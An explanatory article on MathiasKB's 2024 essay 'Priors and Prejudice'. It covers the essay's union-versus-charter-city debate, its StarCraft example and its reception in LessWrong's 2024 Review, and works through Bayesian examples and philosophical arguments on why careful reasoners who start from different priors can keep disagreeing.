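# "Priors and Prejudice": MathiasKB's essay on why careful reasoners disagree

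## What is "Priors and Prejudice", and how did LessWrong judge it?

*Priors and Prejudice* is an essay about how two people can want the same good outcome, look at the same evidence, reason with some care and still end up on opposite sides. MathiasKB posted it on 22 April 2024 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (the EA Forum), two discussion sites with many readers in common. It takes about thirteen minutes to read aloud.

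"Priors and Prejudice" has three parts. In part one, the narrator argues with a member of the Effective Samaritans, an invented socialist twin of effective altruism, over whether labour unions or charter cities (new cities with their own laws and institutions, meant to speed up growth) would do more for poor countries. Part two is about the computer game StarCraft, in which the author chose one of three factions at age 12 and has believed ever since that it was the weakest. In part three, the two altruists find that their donations cancel out and agree to pool their money for whatever randomised trials support. The title plays on Jane Austen's Pride and Prejudice, as each side sees its own starting beliefs as sensible priors and the other side's as prejudice.

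MathiasKB's other posts on the EA Forum go back to 2019 and cover subjects including aid policy, grantmaking, snakebite and bird flu. *What is the EU AI Act and why should you care about it?* (2021) and several others are about artificial intelligence. In a comment on LessWrong, MathiasKB described quitting a well-paid job to work on AI as a policy trainee in the European Parliament, and regretted how little thought had gone into whether that work would make AI any safer.

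The essay assumes some familiarity with effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good. Some of its early influences came from the rationalists, whom Freddie deBoer calls a "loose constellation of bloggers and thinkers" in his book review *Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset*. They gathered around LessWrong and another blog, Overcoming Bias, and the best-known of them now is probably the blogger Scott Alexander. *Book Review*, a LessWrong post on the book *How Minds Change*, traces the rationalists' aim to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 article *Raising the Sanity Waterline*. Its thesis, roughly, is that even the smartest people believe plainly untrue things because nobody has taught them the skills of reasoning, and that those skills are what need to be improved.

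A randomised trial is an experiment that assigns people or places to treatment or comparison groups by chance, so if the groups are large enough and differ afterwards, the treatment is the most likely reason. People who want trials to guide aid are nicknamed "randomistas". The essay's Samaritans start out as randomistas, but some lose patience and turn to politics.

In April 2022, almost exactly two years before writing about the socialist twin, MathiasKB posted *The Fabian society was weirdly similar to the EA movement* on the EA Forum. The Fabian Society is a British socialist society, founded in 1884, that preferred research and gradual reform to revolution. The essay gives the Samaritans Fabian roots and leaves nearly everything else about the movement unchanged.

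### Priors, likelihood ratios and posteriors

The word "prior" comes from the use of Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. A prior is how probable a person thinks a claim is before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is how probable they think it is after taking that evidence into account. The change from prior to posterior depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

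Suppose the claim is that free school meals raise attendance in some district. If the meals work, a survey of head teachers has a 60% chance of showing a rise. If they don't, the chance is 15%, because attendance fluctuates and head teachers tend to be optimistic. A survey that shows a rise has a likelihood ratio of 60 to 15, or 4.

Now take two people, a believer who gives the claim 80% and a doubter who gives it 20%. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The believer's 80% is odds of 4 to 1 in favour, the doubter's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the rule is a single multiplication:

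posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Both people read the survey, and then a second one of equal strength that is independent of the first.

| Surveys read | Believer | Doubter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 (80%) | 1 to 4 (20%) | 60 points |
| One | 16 to 1 (94%) | 1 to 1 (50%) | 44 points |
| Two | 64 to 1 (98.5%) | 4 to 1 (80%) | 18.5 points |

After two surveys, the doubter is exactly as confident as the believer was at the start. A third would bring the believer to 99.6% and the doubter to 94%, so they would nearly agree.

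(People often call this "updating your priors". Strictly, as *Priors*, LessWrong's reference page on the term, points out, nobody changes a prior. You use it to work out a posterior, and that posterior serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.)

The percentages in the table converge only because the evidence pushes both people towards certainty. The believer's odds are still sixteen times the doubter's in every row. If the second survey had pointed the other way with equal force, a likelihood ratio of one quarter, both people would have returned to 80% and 20%. The gap can even widen for a while. A person at 20% and a person at 1% start 19 points apart, but after one survey they are at 50% and 4%, which is 46 points apart. So when evidence is thin or mixed, different priors are enough to keep two honest people in disagreement.

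When a disagreement outlasts a great deal of evidence pointing mostly one way, the two people are probably reading that evidence differently. *Priors* gives the example of a barrel of red and white balls, drawn out one at a time. Someone who thinks each ball got its colour by chance, at some fixed but unknown rate, will expect more red after each red ball. Someone who is sure the barrel started with ten of each colour will expect less, because fewer red balls are left. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about what sort of barrel it is, so the same observation moves their forecasts in opposite directions.

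### Curation and the 2024 Review

Readers on both forums liked the essay. In a short preface to the EA Forum version, MathiasKB called it "easily the weirdest thing I've ever written", and also the best, and told readers who didn't like the first section to skip the rest. By June 2026 it had 256 karma (the total of readers' votes) there, making it MathiasKB's third most popular post on the site, behind one on the closure of the Center for Effective Aid Policy (573) and one on snakebites (319). On LessWrong it had 157 karma and 32 comments in September 2026.

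LessWrong's moderators also curated *Priors and Prejudice*, which means they recommended it to the whole site. They probably did so around the end of June 2024, since a podcast of curated and popular LessWrong posts released a reading of the essay on 2 July, ten weeks after publication. The moderator who wrote the curation notice liked the essay chiefly for its examples, which they found entertaining and likely to be memorable. The forum had already discussed the topic under the name "epistemic luck". *Epistemic Luck* argues that different events in your life would have given you different beliefs, and that you did not choose most of those events, so your beliefs are largely a matter of luck. Its example is decision theory, the study of rational choice, where people's views depend a great deal on whether they live in Berkeley or Oxford.

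In the notice, the moderator found the essay's ending unsatisfactory but admitted to having no better answer. The moderator also worried that people may differ in the likelihood ratios they assign as well as in their priors, in which case new evidence can entrench their views. The school-meals example leaves out this possibility. The moderator thought the topic was timely, given how heated and high-stakes debates had become in 2024.

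Curation and karma record what people thought of a post when it was fairly new. To find out whether they still think so, LessWrong starts a review each December of the posts from the previous year, which are by then at least eleven months old. The moderators argue that a quick experiment can't settle most questions on the forum, so the site needs another way to catch ideas that were exciting but wrong.

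The review of 2024 posts ran in three phases:

1. **Nomination.** Members with voting rights gave preliminary votes to posts that they thought important. A post needed at least two positive votes to go on.
2. **Discussion.** For a month, which the moderators later extended, members wrote reviews, a special kind of comment that evaluates a post in hindsight.
3. **Final vote.** Members voted again, on posts with at least one review. The moderators treated the result as a strong guide to which posts to feature in the "Best of LessWrong" collection, but kept some editorial discretion.

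Every voter had 500 points. A vote of strength 1 used 1 point, strength 4 used 10 and strength 9 used 45. These figures fit a pattern in which each extra unit of strength uses one point more than the unit before it (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10). The 500 points were enough for fifty votes of strength 4 but only eleven of strength 9, and the system scaled down the votes of anyone who went over the limit. The idea is to make people save their strongest votes for the posts they care most about. The moderators also gave more weight to members with more voting power on the site when they counted the final vote.

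Members wrote 4,826 posts in 2024. Of these, 671 were nominated, and 196 received at least one review and a positive vote total. The collection had fifty places, about one for every hundred posts. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

*Priors and Prejudice* ranked 49th in the first-phase nomination standings as of 1 January 2026, roughly the top 1% of the year's posts. But it had no review yet, and it needed one to enter the final vote, however many people had nominated it.

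This rule had an odd side effect, which one member complained about at the time. Even a critical review helps a post that has no other reviews, because any review gets it onto the ballot. Someone who thought that *Priors and Prejudice* did not deserve a place had good reason not to review it, and to hope that nobody else did. Readers had raised many objections in the comments in 2024, but nobody posted any of them as a review.

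*Priors and Prejudice* received one review, a warm one from a LessWrong member. The reviewer called the Effective Samaritans "a little bit of playful ribbing" that was also "not entirely wrong", and thought it a good mental exercise to argue with imaginary people who hold different beliefs for the same sorts of reasons that you hold yours. The reviewer most praised the StarCraft part, expecting that some fan of the game would come across it and suddenly understand the outside view, which means judging your own case by how similar cases usually turn out. The reviewer considered each essay that passes on such a realisation a small win for the rising "sanity waterline", Yudkowsky's phrase from 2009. The reviewer wanted the essay in the collection and would have been sad to see nothing of its kind there.

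The recommender also conceded that the essay was "not earthshaking or a completely new insight". The curator had said much the same about the topic in the curation notice about eighteen months earlier. Both recommended the essay, in effect on LessWrong's behalf, for how it presents an old argument rather than for the argument's originality.

That is a good reason to recommend an essay, but the review gives voters little evidence that this one has lasting value. The moderators had asked reviewers for specific examples, such as having sent a post to seven people and seen it help them understand something, or having changed a plan because of it. This reviewer predicts that the essay will persuade some StarCraft fan but doesn't name anyone it has persuaded. The reviewer also doesn't address any of the objections in the comments or say whether the argument holds.

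*Priors and Prejudice* almost certainly wasn't among the fifty posts from 2024 chosen for LessWrong's "Best of" page. In November 2026 the page had summaries of 49 of them, none describing the essay, and the remaining post had no summary. The essay ranked 49th in the nominations, so a drop of two places would have excluded it. Nobody wrote a review against it, so the vote is also very weak evidence about whether its argument is good.

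## Why can two careful altruists read the same evidence and not agree?

The Effective Samaritans who lose patience with randomised trials point to Scandinavia. They attribute its wealth and equality to the unions and social democratic movements that began there around the 1870s, not to small improvements to charity, and they wonder what would do the same for a poor country today.

The Samaritans argue that employers in many developing countries still cheat workers out of promised pay, and that the workers can't rely on the courts. As a result, people avoid jobs and deals that would have left both sides better off. The Samaritans fear that a stronger legal system, the obvious fix, would also strengthen whoever already holds power. They consider unions safer because employers can't easily capture an organization that exists to oppose them. Reassess Priorities, a fictional research group, concludes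 that unions are promising but very uncertain, and donors start giving to the Developing Unions Project.

A respected economist then accuses the Samaritans of ideological blindness, and complains that nobody has good evidence that stronger unions get contracts enforced. In a popular reply on the Samaritans' forum, a commenter argues that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence, that the professor cares too much about data to engage with the arguments, and that economics is a bankrupt science full of activists anyway.

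The narrator goes on to respond in much the same way. The narrator does have one decent argument against crediting unions with Scandinavia's prosperity, which is that the descendants of Scandinavians who had already left for America do just as well. But the narrator admits to not knowing enough to dispute the labour historians' analysis, and distrusts them anyway. The narrator would rather fund charter cities, and points to China, whose boom many economic historians credit to Deng Xiaoping's decision to open four special economic zones with market-friendly rules.

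The Samaritan suggests that every charter city has failed. The narrator answers that nobody has tried a real one, and that Honduras came closest, but its socialist government outlawed the project when it had barely begun. The Samaritan replies that nobody has tried real socialism either, because ruling elites always took it over, and that Scandinavia came closest. They then accuse each other, in unison, of relying on theory and the hand-waving of biased academics.

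Honduras's Supreme Court struck down the law behind the zones later in 2024. Pineda (2026), in *Próspera*, objects that the economy minister still signed an agreement in July 2026 with the technical secretary of Próspera, one of the zones. By September the attorney general had filed a criminal complaint accusing the secretary of treason, Quintero reported in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (2026). Both characters could cite this in their favour. The narrator would say that politicians never gave the idea a chance, and the Samaritan would say that a city with its own laws is bound to end up in this sort of fight.

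### How beliefs decide which sources to trust

MathiasKB describes the deadlock with a logician's joke, "My modus ponens, their modus tollens." Modus ponens is the inference "if A then B; A; therefore B", and modus tollens is "if A then B; not B; therefore not A". Suppose both people accept that if the labour historians are competent, then unions help. The Samaritan trusts the historians and concludes that unions help, while the narrator doubts that unions help and concludes that the historians aren't competent.

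With probabilities in place of certainties, this can push two people further apart even though neither makes a mistake. Say a labour historian publishes a report that unions help poor countries. A reliable historian would come to that conclusion 90% of the time if it is true, and 10% of the time if it is false. A slanted historian would come to it 90% of the time either way, so a report from a slanted historian is worthless as evidence. The Samaritan is 80% sure that unions help and 90% sure that this historian is reliable. The narrator gives the same two claims 20% and 10%. (The numbers are made up for illustration. MathiasKB doesn't give any.)

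Before the report comes out, the narrator has four possibilities to consider. The chance that each one is true and also leads to a favourable report is:

- unions help, reliable historian: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8%
- unions help, slanted historian: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 16.2%
- unions don't help, reliable historian: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8%
- unions don't help, slanted historian: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 64.8%

These add up to 83.6%. The cases where unions help make up 18 of those 83.6 points, or 21.5%, and the cases where the historian is slanted make up 81, or 97%. The same calculation gives a very different result for the Samaritan.

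| Belief | Samaritan, before | Samaritan, after | Narrator, before | Narrator, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions help | 80% | 95% | 20% | 21.5% |
| The historian is slanted | 10% | 12% | 90% | 97% |

The gap between the Samaritan and the narrator over unions grows from 60 percentage points to almost 74. The Samaritan's odds start at 16 times the narrator's, as in the school-meals example, but here the ratio rises to about 73.

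This is the case the curator worried about: the report has a likelihood ratio of 5 for the Samaritan and about 1.1 for the narrator. They agree completely about how reliable and slanted historians behave, and disagree only about which kind this one is. So the different ratios come from a second prior, about the source. (People could also disagree about how a reliable historian behaves, which would be harder to sort out, since they wouldn't even agree on what a good report looks like.)

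More favourable reports from the same historian would hardly help. The figure for unions would never rise above 21.7%, however many the narrator read, because a slanted historian would have written them all anyway. About thirty favourable reports from thirty different historians, each distrusted just as much, would raise it to 80%, but only if their slants were independent. Someone who distrusts labour historians as a profession will suspect that they are all slanted the same way.

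A labour historian who reported that unions *don't* help would have a much larger effect. The narrator's trust in that historian would rise from 10% to 45%, the Samaritan's confidence in unions would fall from 80% to 33%, and the gap between them would shrink to about 21 points. So the two should pay most attention when a source goes against its supposed bias. That never happens in the Part I debate, where each quotes only experts whom the other has already dismissed.

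### Trapped priors

The narrator in the example can still be persuaded, though with difficulty. Scott Alexander uses the term "trapped prior" for a worse case, a belief so strong that evidence against it no longer weakens it and may even strengthen it. MathiasKB uses the term in Part II for a stubborn belief about StarCraft.

Alexander starts with perception. The brain mixes raw experience with expectations, and we notice only the mixture. If you dye a white wine red, many people will say it tastes like red wine. This mixing is usually harmless, and even useful. You should believe a friend in California who claims to have seen a coyote, but want more proof if the friend claims to have seen a polar bear.

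A phobia shows how prior beliefs can distort the way people read evidence. Someone terrified of dogs who is locked in a room with a calm Rottweiler may come out more frightened than they went in. They may mistake a playful bound for an attack and a whine for a growl, or simply have a miserable time and associate the misery with dogs. Either way, they treat an encounter with a harmless dog as more evidence that dogs are dreadful. In effect, they count their prior twice, first in deciding what happened and then in deciding what it shows about dogs.

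In the union example, the narrator knows what the historian concluded and moves towards it, though only by a point and a half. A narrator with a trapped prior would instead read a favourable report and become *more* sure that unions are useless. Bayes' rule allows the small update but, on the example's assumptions, rules out an update in the wrong direction.

Telling the two apart from the outside is harder than Alexander suggests. His main political evidence is a 1979 experiment in which psychologists gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies of about equal quality, one favoring each side. Both groups rated the study they agreed with as better done and said they had become more certain of their views. Alexander treats this pattern as a sure sign of a trapped prior.

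Two people can follow Bayes' rule, read the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose the Samaritan and the narrator each read a labour historian's report in favour of unions and an economist's report against them. The Samaritan gives the historian a 90% chance of being reliable and the economist 10%, and the narrator does the reverse. The Samaritan's confidence in unions then rises from 80% to 95%, while the narrator's falls from 20% to 5%, so the gap between them grows from 60 points to 90. This happens because each distrusts one side's researchers in advance. If they trusted both equally, the reports would cancel out. The 1979 result could therefore be a trapped prior or ordinary reasoning by people who already had firm views about whom to believe.

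Alexander also doubts that any prior is trapped for good. He suspects that a stuck belief can withstand as much evidence as an ordinary person is likely to meet, but that enough evidence would still change it. Some readers of the essay agreed that political beliefs change. One argued that people often leave movements once they pass a private threshold, mostly without announcing it. Another had gone from social democracy to communism, then to libertarianism after finding LessWrong, and then to monarchism.

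### Can it be rational to start from different priors?

The union example takes the 80% and the 20% for granted. Whether anyone is entitled to keep such a number, after meeting an equally thoughtful person with a different one, is a separate question. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gives a strict answer. (Robin Hanson is an economist, and one of the early influences MathiasKB names in Part II.)

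Hanson imagines an earlier version of you, who doesn't yet know which priors you and everyone else will get. This earlier you has beliefs about the process that hands them out, whether that is genes, upbringing or something else, and about how its results relate to the facts. Hanson calls these beliefs a *pre-prior*. His condition, *pre-rationality*, is that your actual prior must be what the earlier you would believe after learning who got which prior:

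pre-prior probability of a claim, given everyone's priors = your prior probability of that claim

Suppose the narrator thinks a coin toss decided which of the two people would start at 20% on unions and which at 80%. The toss has nothing to do with unions, so learning how the coin landed can't change the earlier narrator's view of them, and the left-hand side of the equation is the same number either way. But the right-hand side is 20% if the coin landed heads and 80% if it landed tails. No pre-prior can satisfy both, so the narrator has to give up either the belief that a coin decided the starting points or the disagreement.

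To keep the 20%, the narrator must believe the much bolder claim that the process would have given the narrator a low prior only where unions really were less likely to help. The narrator must also believe that the Samaritan's prior adds no information about unions once the narrator's is known.

Hanson gives the example of two astronomers with the same data, one of whom thinks the universe is finite and the other infinite. Their genes don't justify the disagreement, since nobody is more likely to inherit a particular gene because the universe is finite. Upbringing doesn't justify it either. Some children may learn more than others from the adults around them, but that is a difference in information, which Hanson counts separately from priors.

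On this argument, two people can rationally hold different priors only if each thinks their own came from a better source. *Priors* applies this to the leaders of two political parties, neither of whom can show that his beliefs are better unless he can show that whatever produced his priors tracks reality better.

This is awkward for the essay. In Part II the narrator admits that these starting beliefs look arbitrary. If Hanson is right, you can't admit that and carry on at 20% as before. (His argument doesn't tell you what number to move to, though. It shows only that your beliefs about unions and your beliefs about yourself don't fit together.)

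Hanson noted in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that journals rejected his paper eight times before one accepted it, and that twelve years later it had 17 citations, far fewer than he thought it deserved. A later LessWrong post, *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, judges the argument "not clearly right" but well worth careful thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky is less strict. He thinks every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, so finding some bias in the process that gave you a prior doesn't automatically oblige you to drop it. That seems a fair reason not to throw out all your beliefs at once, but it gives the narrator no reason to prefer their own prior to the Samaritan's, because the Samaritan can make the same argument.

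### Are priors really to blame?

Several readers thought MathiasKB was too easy on both characters. One called the defence circular because you blame your stuck priors for not changing your mind, then excuse those priors by saying that they are stuck. This reader argued that someone who really thinks the evidence fits both worldviews about equally well has little reason to fund either charter cities or unions, and should fund both if the point of the donation is to learn something.

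I̶t is too harsh to say that anyone with a stuck belief must be ignoring the data.

The narrator in the union example took the historian's report into account correctly, and their view still barely changed. But the reader has a point about the argument in Part I. The narrator sets Honduras aside because it wasn't a real charter city, then counts China's zones, which weren't charter cities either. The Samaritan likewise sets aside failed socialist states but counts Scandinavia. No prior can justify this, because if an imperfect example that succeeded makes you more confident, one that failed has to make you less confident, at least a little.

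A donor needs a charter city to survive as well as to bring growth. The Honduran project is therefore relevant, even though the narrator could answer that politics killed it and that it doesn't show whether charter cities bring growth. Another reader pointed out that a country able to give a charter city the legal change and stability it needs could probably liberalize its whole economy just as easily.

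One reader made a different complaint, that people can disagree without having different priors. They may have had different experiences, seen the same evidence in a different order, or drawn different conclusions by chance. Someone replied that a Bayesian can account for all of this. The first reader answered that this was beside the point, since none of it requires the two people to have started with different priors.

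I think the objector is mostly right. The narrator and the Samaritan have each spent years reading different historians and economists, so most of what MathiasKB calls their priors must be posteriors from earlier evidence. They now have the same evidence in front of them, but they learned whom to trust from different sources. The distinction between priors and posteriors matters in practice, because if two people disagree over what they have read, they can swap reading lists.

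The order in which people read evidence probably affects what they conclude, though it wouldn't for a perfect Bayesian, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Someone with no view on unions might read a labour historian first, be convinced, and then dismiss the economist who disagrees. Had they read the economist first, they might have dismissed the historian.

Experience can explain only some of the disagreement, though. In Hanson's view, honest truth-seekers with the same priors shouldn't keep disagreeing once they know each other's opinions, since each would treat the other's opinion as a sign of evidence they hadn't seen. The narrator and the Samaritan know each other's opinions, and neither changes their mind. So either their priors differ or, more likely, I think, they aren't reasoning as well as the essay's readers might assume.

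The most detailed objection on the EA Forum was that the two characters shouldn't disagree so much. The commenter recalled that the German Social Democrats of the 1870s had demanded the secret ballot, free speech and more power for the elected parliament, which any liberal of the time could have supported. Four Fabians founded the London School of Economics to improve society through research. The commenter thought that social democrats and libertarians today who both want to do the most good would agree on reducing corruption, protecting elections, building governments that can do their basic jobs, and scrapping regulations that only enrich the elite. The commenter saw a fondness for unions as a difference of emphasis by comparison.

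Two other readers thought the Samaritan's line "real socialism hasn't been tried" was something a Marxist or a Trotskyist would say, and didn't suit a movement that admires Scandinavia. A third asked why the Samaritans would oppose charter cities at all.

These readers show that MathiasKB exaggerated the conflict to make the story work. An American libertarian and a Danish social democrat would both rather live in Denmark than in Mao's China, and they may both be willing to fund some of the same projects. But agreeing about Denmark doesn't tell them why Denmark is rich, and a donor choosing between unions and charter cities needs to know that. In reply to the curator, MathiasKB claimed only that priors are pervasive and hard to see past. Two people who agree on nearly everything else can still disagree about where to donate next.

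## What does the StarCraft example show about where beliefs come from?

Part II of *Priors and Prejudice* turns from charity to StarCraft, a strategy game in which two players build armies and try to destroy each other. Each player chooses the human Terrans, the insect-like Zerg swarm, or the Protoss, an alien race with advanced technology. These factions require different skills, so serious players practise one almost exclusively.

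MathiasKB started playing Terran at 12, had played over ten thousand matches with it by 16, and in 2016 was skipping school to compete in tournaments. Playing Terran meant spending hours practicing how to split marines (spread foot soldiers out so that one blast doesn't kill them all), a chore that only Terran players have. It also meant losing to Zerg and Protoss tricks that seemed unfair. Opponents complained about Terran tricks too, but MathiasKB was sure that those never worked against good players.

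StarCraft players write long forum posts, with statistics, arguing that their own faction is the weakest. If Terrans have won a lot of tournaments, a Terran player credits a few exceptional people and points to the grandmaster rankings, where Terrans do worse. According to one conspiracy theory, professional Zerg players secretly start quarrels between the other two camps to distract them from how strong Zerg has become. People who switch factions admit they were wrong about which is the hardest, and now say it is their new one. People who play a random faction each match mostly find the three about equal, but everyone else distrusts them.

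The author knows all this and stopped competing almost a decade ago, but is still convinced that Terran was the weakest faction at the time. The author writes that a version of themselves who had picked another faction would have disagreed, "but they would have been wrong".

MathiasKB then finds the same pattern in politics. In seventh grade, the author defended unregulated human biological enhancement to a disbelieving teacher, while still unable to explain basic calculus. Later, rationalists and free-market economists such as Robin Hanson seemed to the author to have the clearest arguments and the best evidence. With a different first instinct, the author might have dismissed Hanson and been won over by Thomas Piketty, the French economist known for his work on inequality. The match between early instincts and later conclusions looks suspicious, but the author can't see what to have done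 differently.

### At least two thirds must be wrong

At most one of StarCraft's three factions can be the weakest. If players are spread evenly across the three and each thinks their own faction is the weakest, at least two thirds of them are wrong. If two factions tie for last place, every player is wrong. If players are spread unevenly, the share who are right can't be larger than the share who play the most popular faction.

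This doesn't show that the author is wrong about Terran, but it does show that being convinced is very weak evidence. Suppose exactly one faction is the weakest, and each is equally likely to be. Say 90% of the people who play it think theirs is the weakest, but so do 80% of the people who play the other two. For a player who is convinced, the likelihood ratio is 90 to 80, or 1.125, which raises the probability from 33% to 36%. (These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever nearly everyone complains.)

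The two-thirds argument works only if everyone means the same thing by "weakest". A faction could come last in tournaments and first in the grandmaster rankings, so two players using different measures could disagree and both be right. The essay also moves between "weakest" and "most difficult", but a faction could be very hard to play and still win most of its matches when experts play it. The agreement probably looks stronger on forums than it is, since players who think the game is fair have little reason to post.

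The arithmetic doesn't apply to Part I. Unions and charter cities could both help poor countries, or neither could, so the narrator and the Samaritan may both be right about their own projects.

### Different priors or different experience?

A 12-year-old who has just picked Terran probably has no opinion about which faction is weakest. Players form that opinion by playing, so it is a posterior rather than a prior, based on ten thousand matches as Terran that no Zerg player has had.

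Suppose each faction has ten chores as tiresome as splitting marines, and players do all ten of their own but notice only four of each opponent's. Three players, one from each faction, start with no opinion and count honestly. Each counts ten chores for their own faction and four for each of the others, and concludes that their own job is the hardest. They forget that they would have noticed more of their own chores whichever faction they played, a mistake they can make even with identical priors.

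This makes StarCraft a poor analogy for the argument about unions, in which both people are supposed to have the same evidence.

The players who switch factions also suggest that experience is doing most of the work. If no evidence could reach them, they would go on believing that their old faction was the weakest. Instead, they change their minds when their experience changes. One LessWrong reader made a similar point about people who play all three factions. They had to start with one of them, so if that first choice had trapped their priors, they could never have come to think the factions were equal. (Some of them may never have thought otherwise, though. People who expect the factions to be equal are probably more likely to play at random.)

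The switchers' new opinion isn't strong evidence either, because they have given up thousands of matches of practice and any unfamiliar faction would feel hard. The author asks why nobody who thinks another faction is overpowered switches to it and starts winning tournaments. The lost practice explains this, since a Terran player could be right that Zerg is stronger and still win more matches as Terran.

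### Headwinds and tailwinds

The psychologists Shai Davidai and Tom Gilovich call the tendency to notice your difficulties more than your advantages the "headwinds/tailwinds asymmetry". Gilovich explained the name on the podcast *Choiceology* with the example of cycling. You can't stop noticing the wind when you ride into it, but when it's at your back, you enjoy it briefly and then forget about it. You have to pay attention to obstacles to get past them, but you can benefit from help without noticing it.

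Davidai and Gilovich published seven studies of the asymmetry in 2016. Democrats and Republicans both claimed the electoral map worked against their own party, the same pattern as in the StarCraft example. Football fans focused too much on the hard games on their team's schedule. People thought their parents had been harder on them than their siblings would admit. Academics thought journal reviewers, grant panels and tenure committees treated their own subfield more harshly than others.

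People who dwelt on the obstacles they had faced could also come to feel unfairly treated, and were then more inclined to endorse morally questionable behaviour.

The closest parallel to StarCraft is a study at Williams College, which Gilovich described on the podcast. His former student Ken Savitsky asked the college's athletes how much their sport got in the way of their coursework and social life, and asked the same about every other sport. On average, they thought their own sport interfered the most. Gilovich gave no figures, so it isn't clear how large the difference was.

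In a laboratory experiment by Gilovich and his colleagues, participants did a number of trials of two tasks, one slower and more annoying than the other, and then estimated what share had been the annoying kind. They guessed too high. Gilovich thinks people answer an easier question, about how much time they spent on each task. He would bet that hikers make the same mistake on the 211-mile route between Yosemite Valley and Mount Whitney. The uphill shares for people walking south and people walking north must add up to 100%, but he expects their estimates to add up to more, because climbing takes longer. Spending hours splitting marines could make Terran seem harder in the same way.

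In later work with a colleague, however, Davidai and Gilovich found that people do notice one kind of advantage, help from other people. They asked 281 Americans to complete a sentence about what had made their lives either easier or harder. Among those asked about advantages, 61% began with something social, such as family or friends, compared with 30% of those asked about disadvantages. A faction's strengths don't come from other people's help, so they are the sort of advantage that people tend to overlook.

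An older set of experiments suggests a different explanation. *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions* (Windschitl, Kruger and Simms, 2003) describes six, involving course grades, a trivia game and poker, in which people faced handicaps or advantages that applied equally to all competitors. Shared handicaps tended to make people less confident of winning, and shared advantages more confident, even though neither gave anyone an edge. So these people did notice what helped them, but forgot that it helped their opponents too. On this account, StarCraft players think they are at a disadvantage because they mostly focus on how hard the game is for them and overlook that it is hard for their opponents too.

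Either explanation works for StarCraft, but neither explains much about the seventh-grader, because the author had no experience of bioenhancement to overcount. An arbitrary choice in StarCraft led to one-sided experience, which led to a belief. The political belief seems to have come first and to have influenced which writers the author found convincing.

### Does an accidental cause count against a belief?

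The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a similar worry about himself. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though they all knew the same arguments. The distinction is between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth also depends on facts about the world. Cohen seemed to accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is not a good reason to believe it.

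In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when a discovery like this should make you less confident. An irrelevant influence is anything that affected your belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Practically every belief has some, so if each one were a reason to abandon the belief, we would have to give up almost everything we think.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that if you have good reasons for a belief, you still have them after learning that a different upbringing would have led you to believe something else, and you can count yourself lucky. Vavova objects that this would let you ignore even overwhelming evidence that you had made a mistake. If you found out that someone had hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine. Philosophers call this kind of evidence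 "higher-order" because it concerns how well you have reasoned. Another example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, is realising that you would have had a different religion if you had grown up in a different community.

Vavova imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become so convinced it works that you buy your grandmother a puppy. The researchers then email to say that half the participants saw videos with hidden cues, and that everyone in that half interpreted the data as the cues suggested. They won't tell you which half you were in. It would be a terrible response to conclude that you weren't primed because pet therapy works and you believe that it does.

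The researcher who ran the experiment *can* say this. Somebody could have primed the researcher too, but only in the way that any of us could be a brain in a vat. You have been told there is a 50% chance that it happened to you. Vavova's rule is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken, and that you have to judge this without relying on the belief itself or the arguments for it.

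Cohen probably should have worried. Both before and after studying at Oxford, he thought the two schools were equally good places to learn philosophy. Since they produced opposite opinions, at least one was misleading its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. If he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was magnetic and Oxford's was dull, he could have suspected that Harvard students were the ones swayed by charisma.

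By this standard, the author's belief about Terran is very hard to defend. The author picked the faction arbitrarily, knows that players of other factions feel the same way about theirs, and offers no independent reason to think that Terran players judge the game better. Saying that the author's other self "would have been wrong" is the same response the puppy owner gives.

The political case is less clear. A seventh-grader who knows almost nothing about biology has an obvious reason not to be confident about bioenhancement, but the adult has read a lot since. It is suspicious that the adult was convinced by the authors who agreed with the child, but the same would happen to someone whose first instincts were correct. So the match doesn't show that Hanson is wrong, only that finding him convincing is weaker evidence than it feels like.

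Hanson's demand for a better source of priors is harder for the author to meet than Vavova's rule. Vavova rejects a similar demand, that you must have independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken, because nobody could meet it for all their beliefs at once. You would have to prove, without relying on anything you believe, that you weren't a brain in a vat.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. If so, learning that you would have come to a different conclusion elsewhere needn't mean that either conclusion is irrational. This might apply to part of the disagreement over bioenhancement, but it doesn't help with the StarCraft example because, as Vavova points out, you can still violate your own standards. MathiasKB admits to having done so.

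When such a discovery is worrying but not serious enough to make you give up the belief, Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that it still gives you a reason to do something about the worry. You aren't obliged to, but it would be to your credit. This is a decent answer to the author's question about what to have done differently. One LessWrong commenter gave the practical version, which was to read both Hanson and Piketty. (The commenter considered them practically cousins, and recommended the nineteenth-century economist Friedrich List for a real contrast.)

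### Does the essay give up too soon?

A reader on the EA Forum doubted that altruists are much like StarCraft players, because players have an obvious interest in believing their faction is weak. The reader thought donors should find it easier to change their minds because they have less at stake. This reader had started by reading Scott Alexander, then added academic texts and moved left. The reader also thought academics in different countries and generations mostly converge on left-wing ideas, while StarCraft players stay evenly divided.

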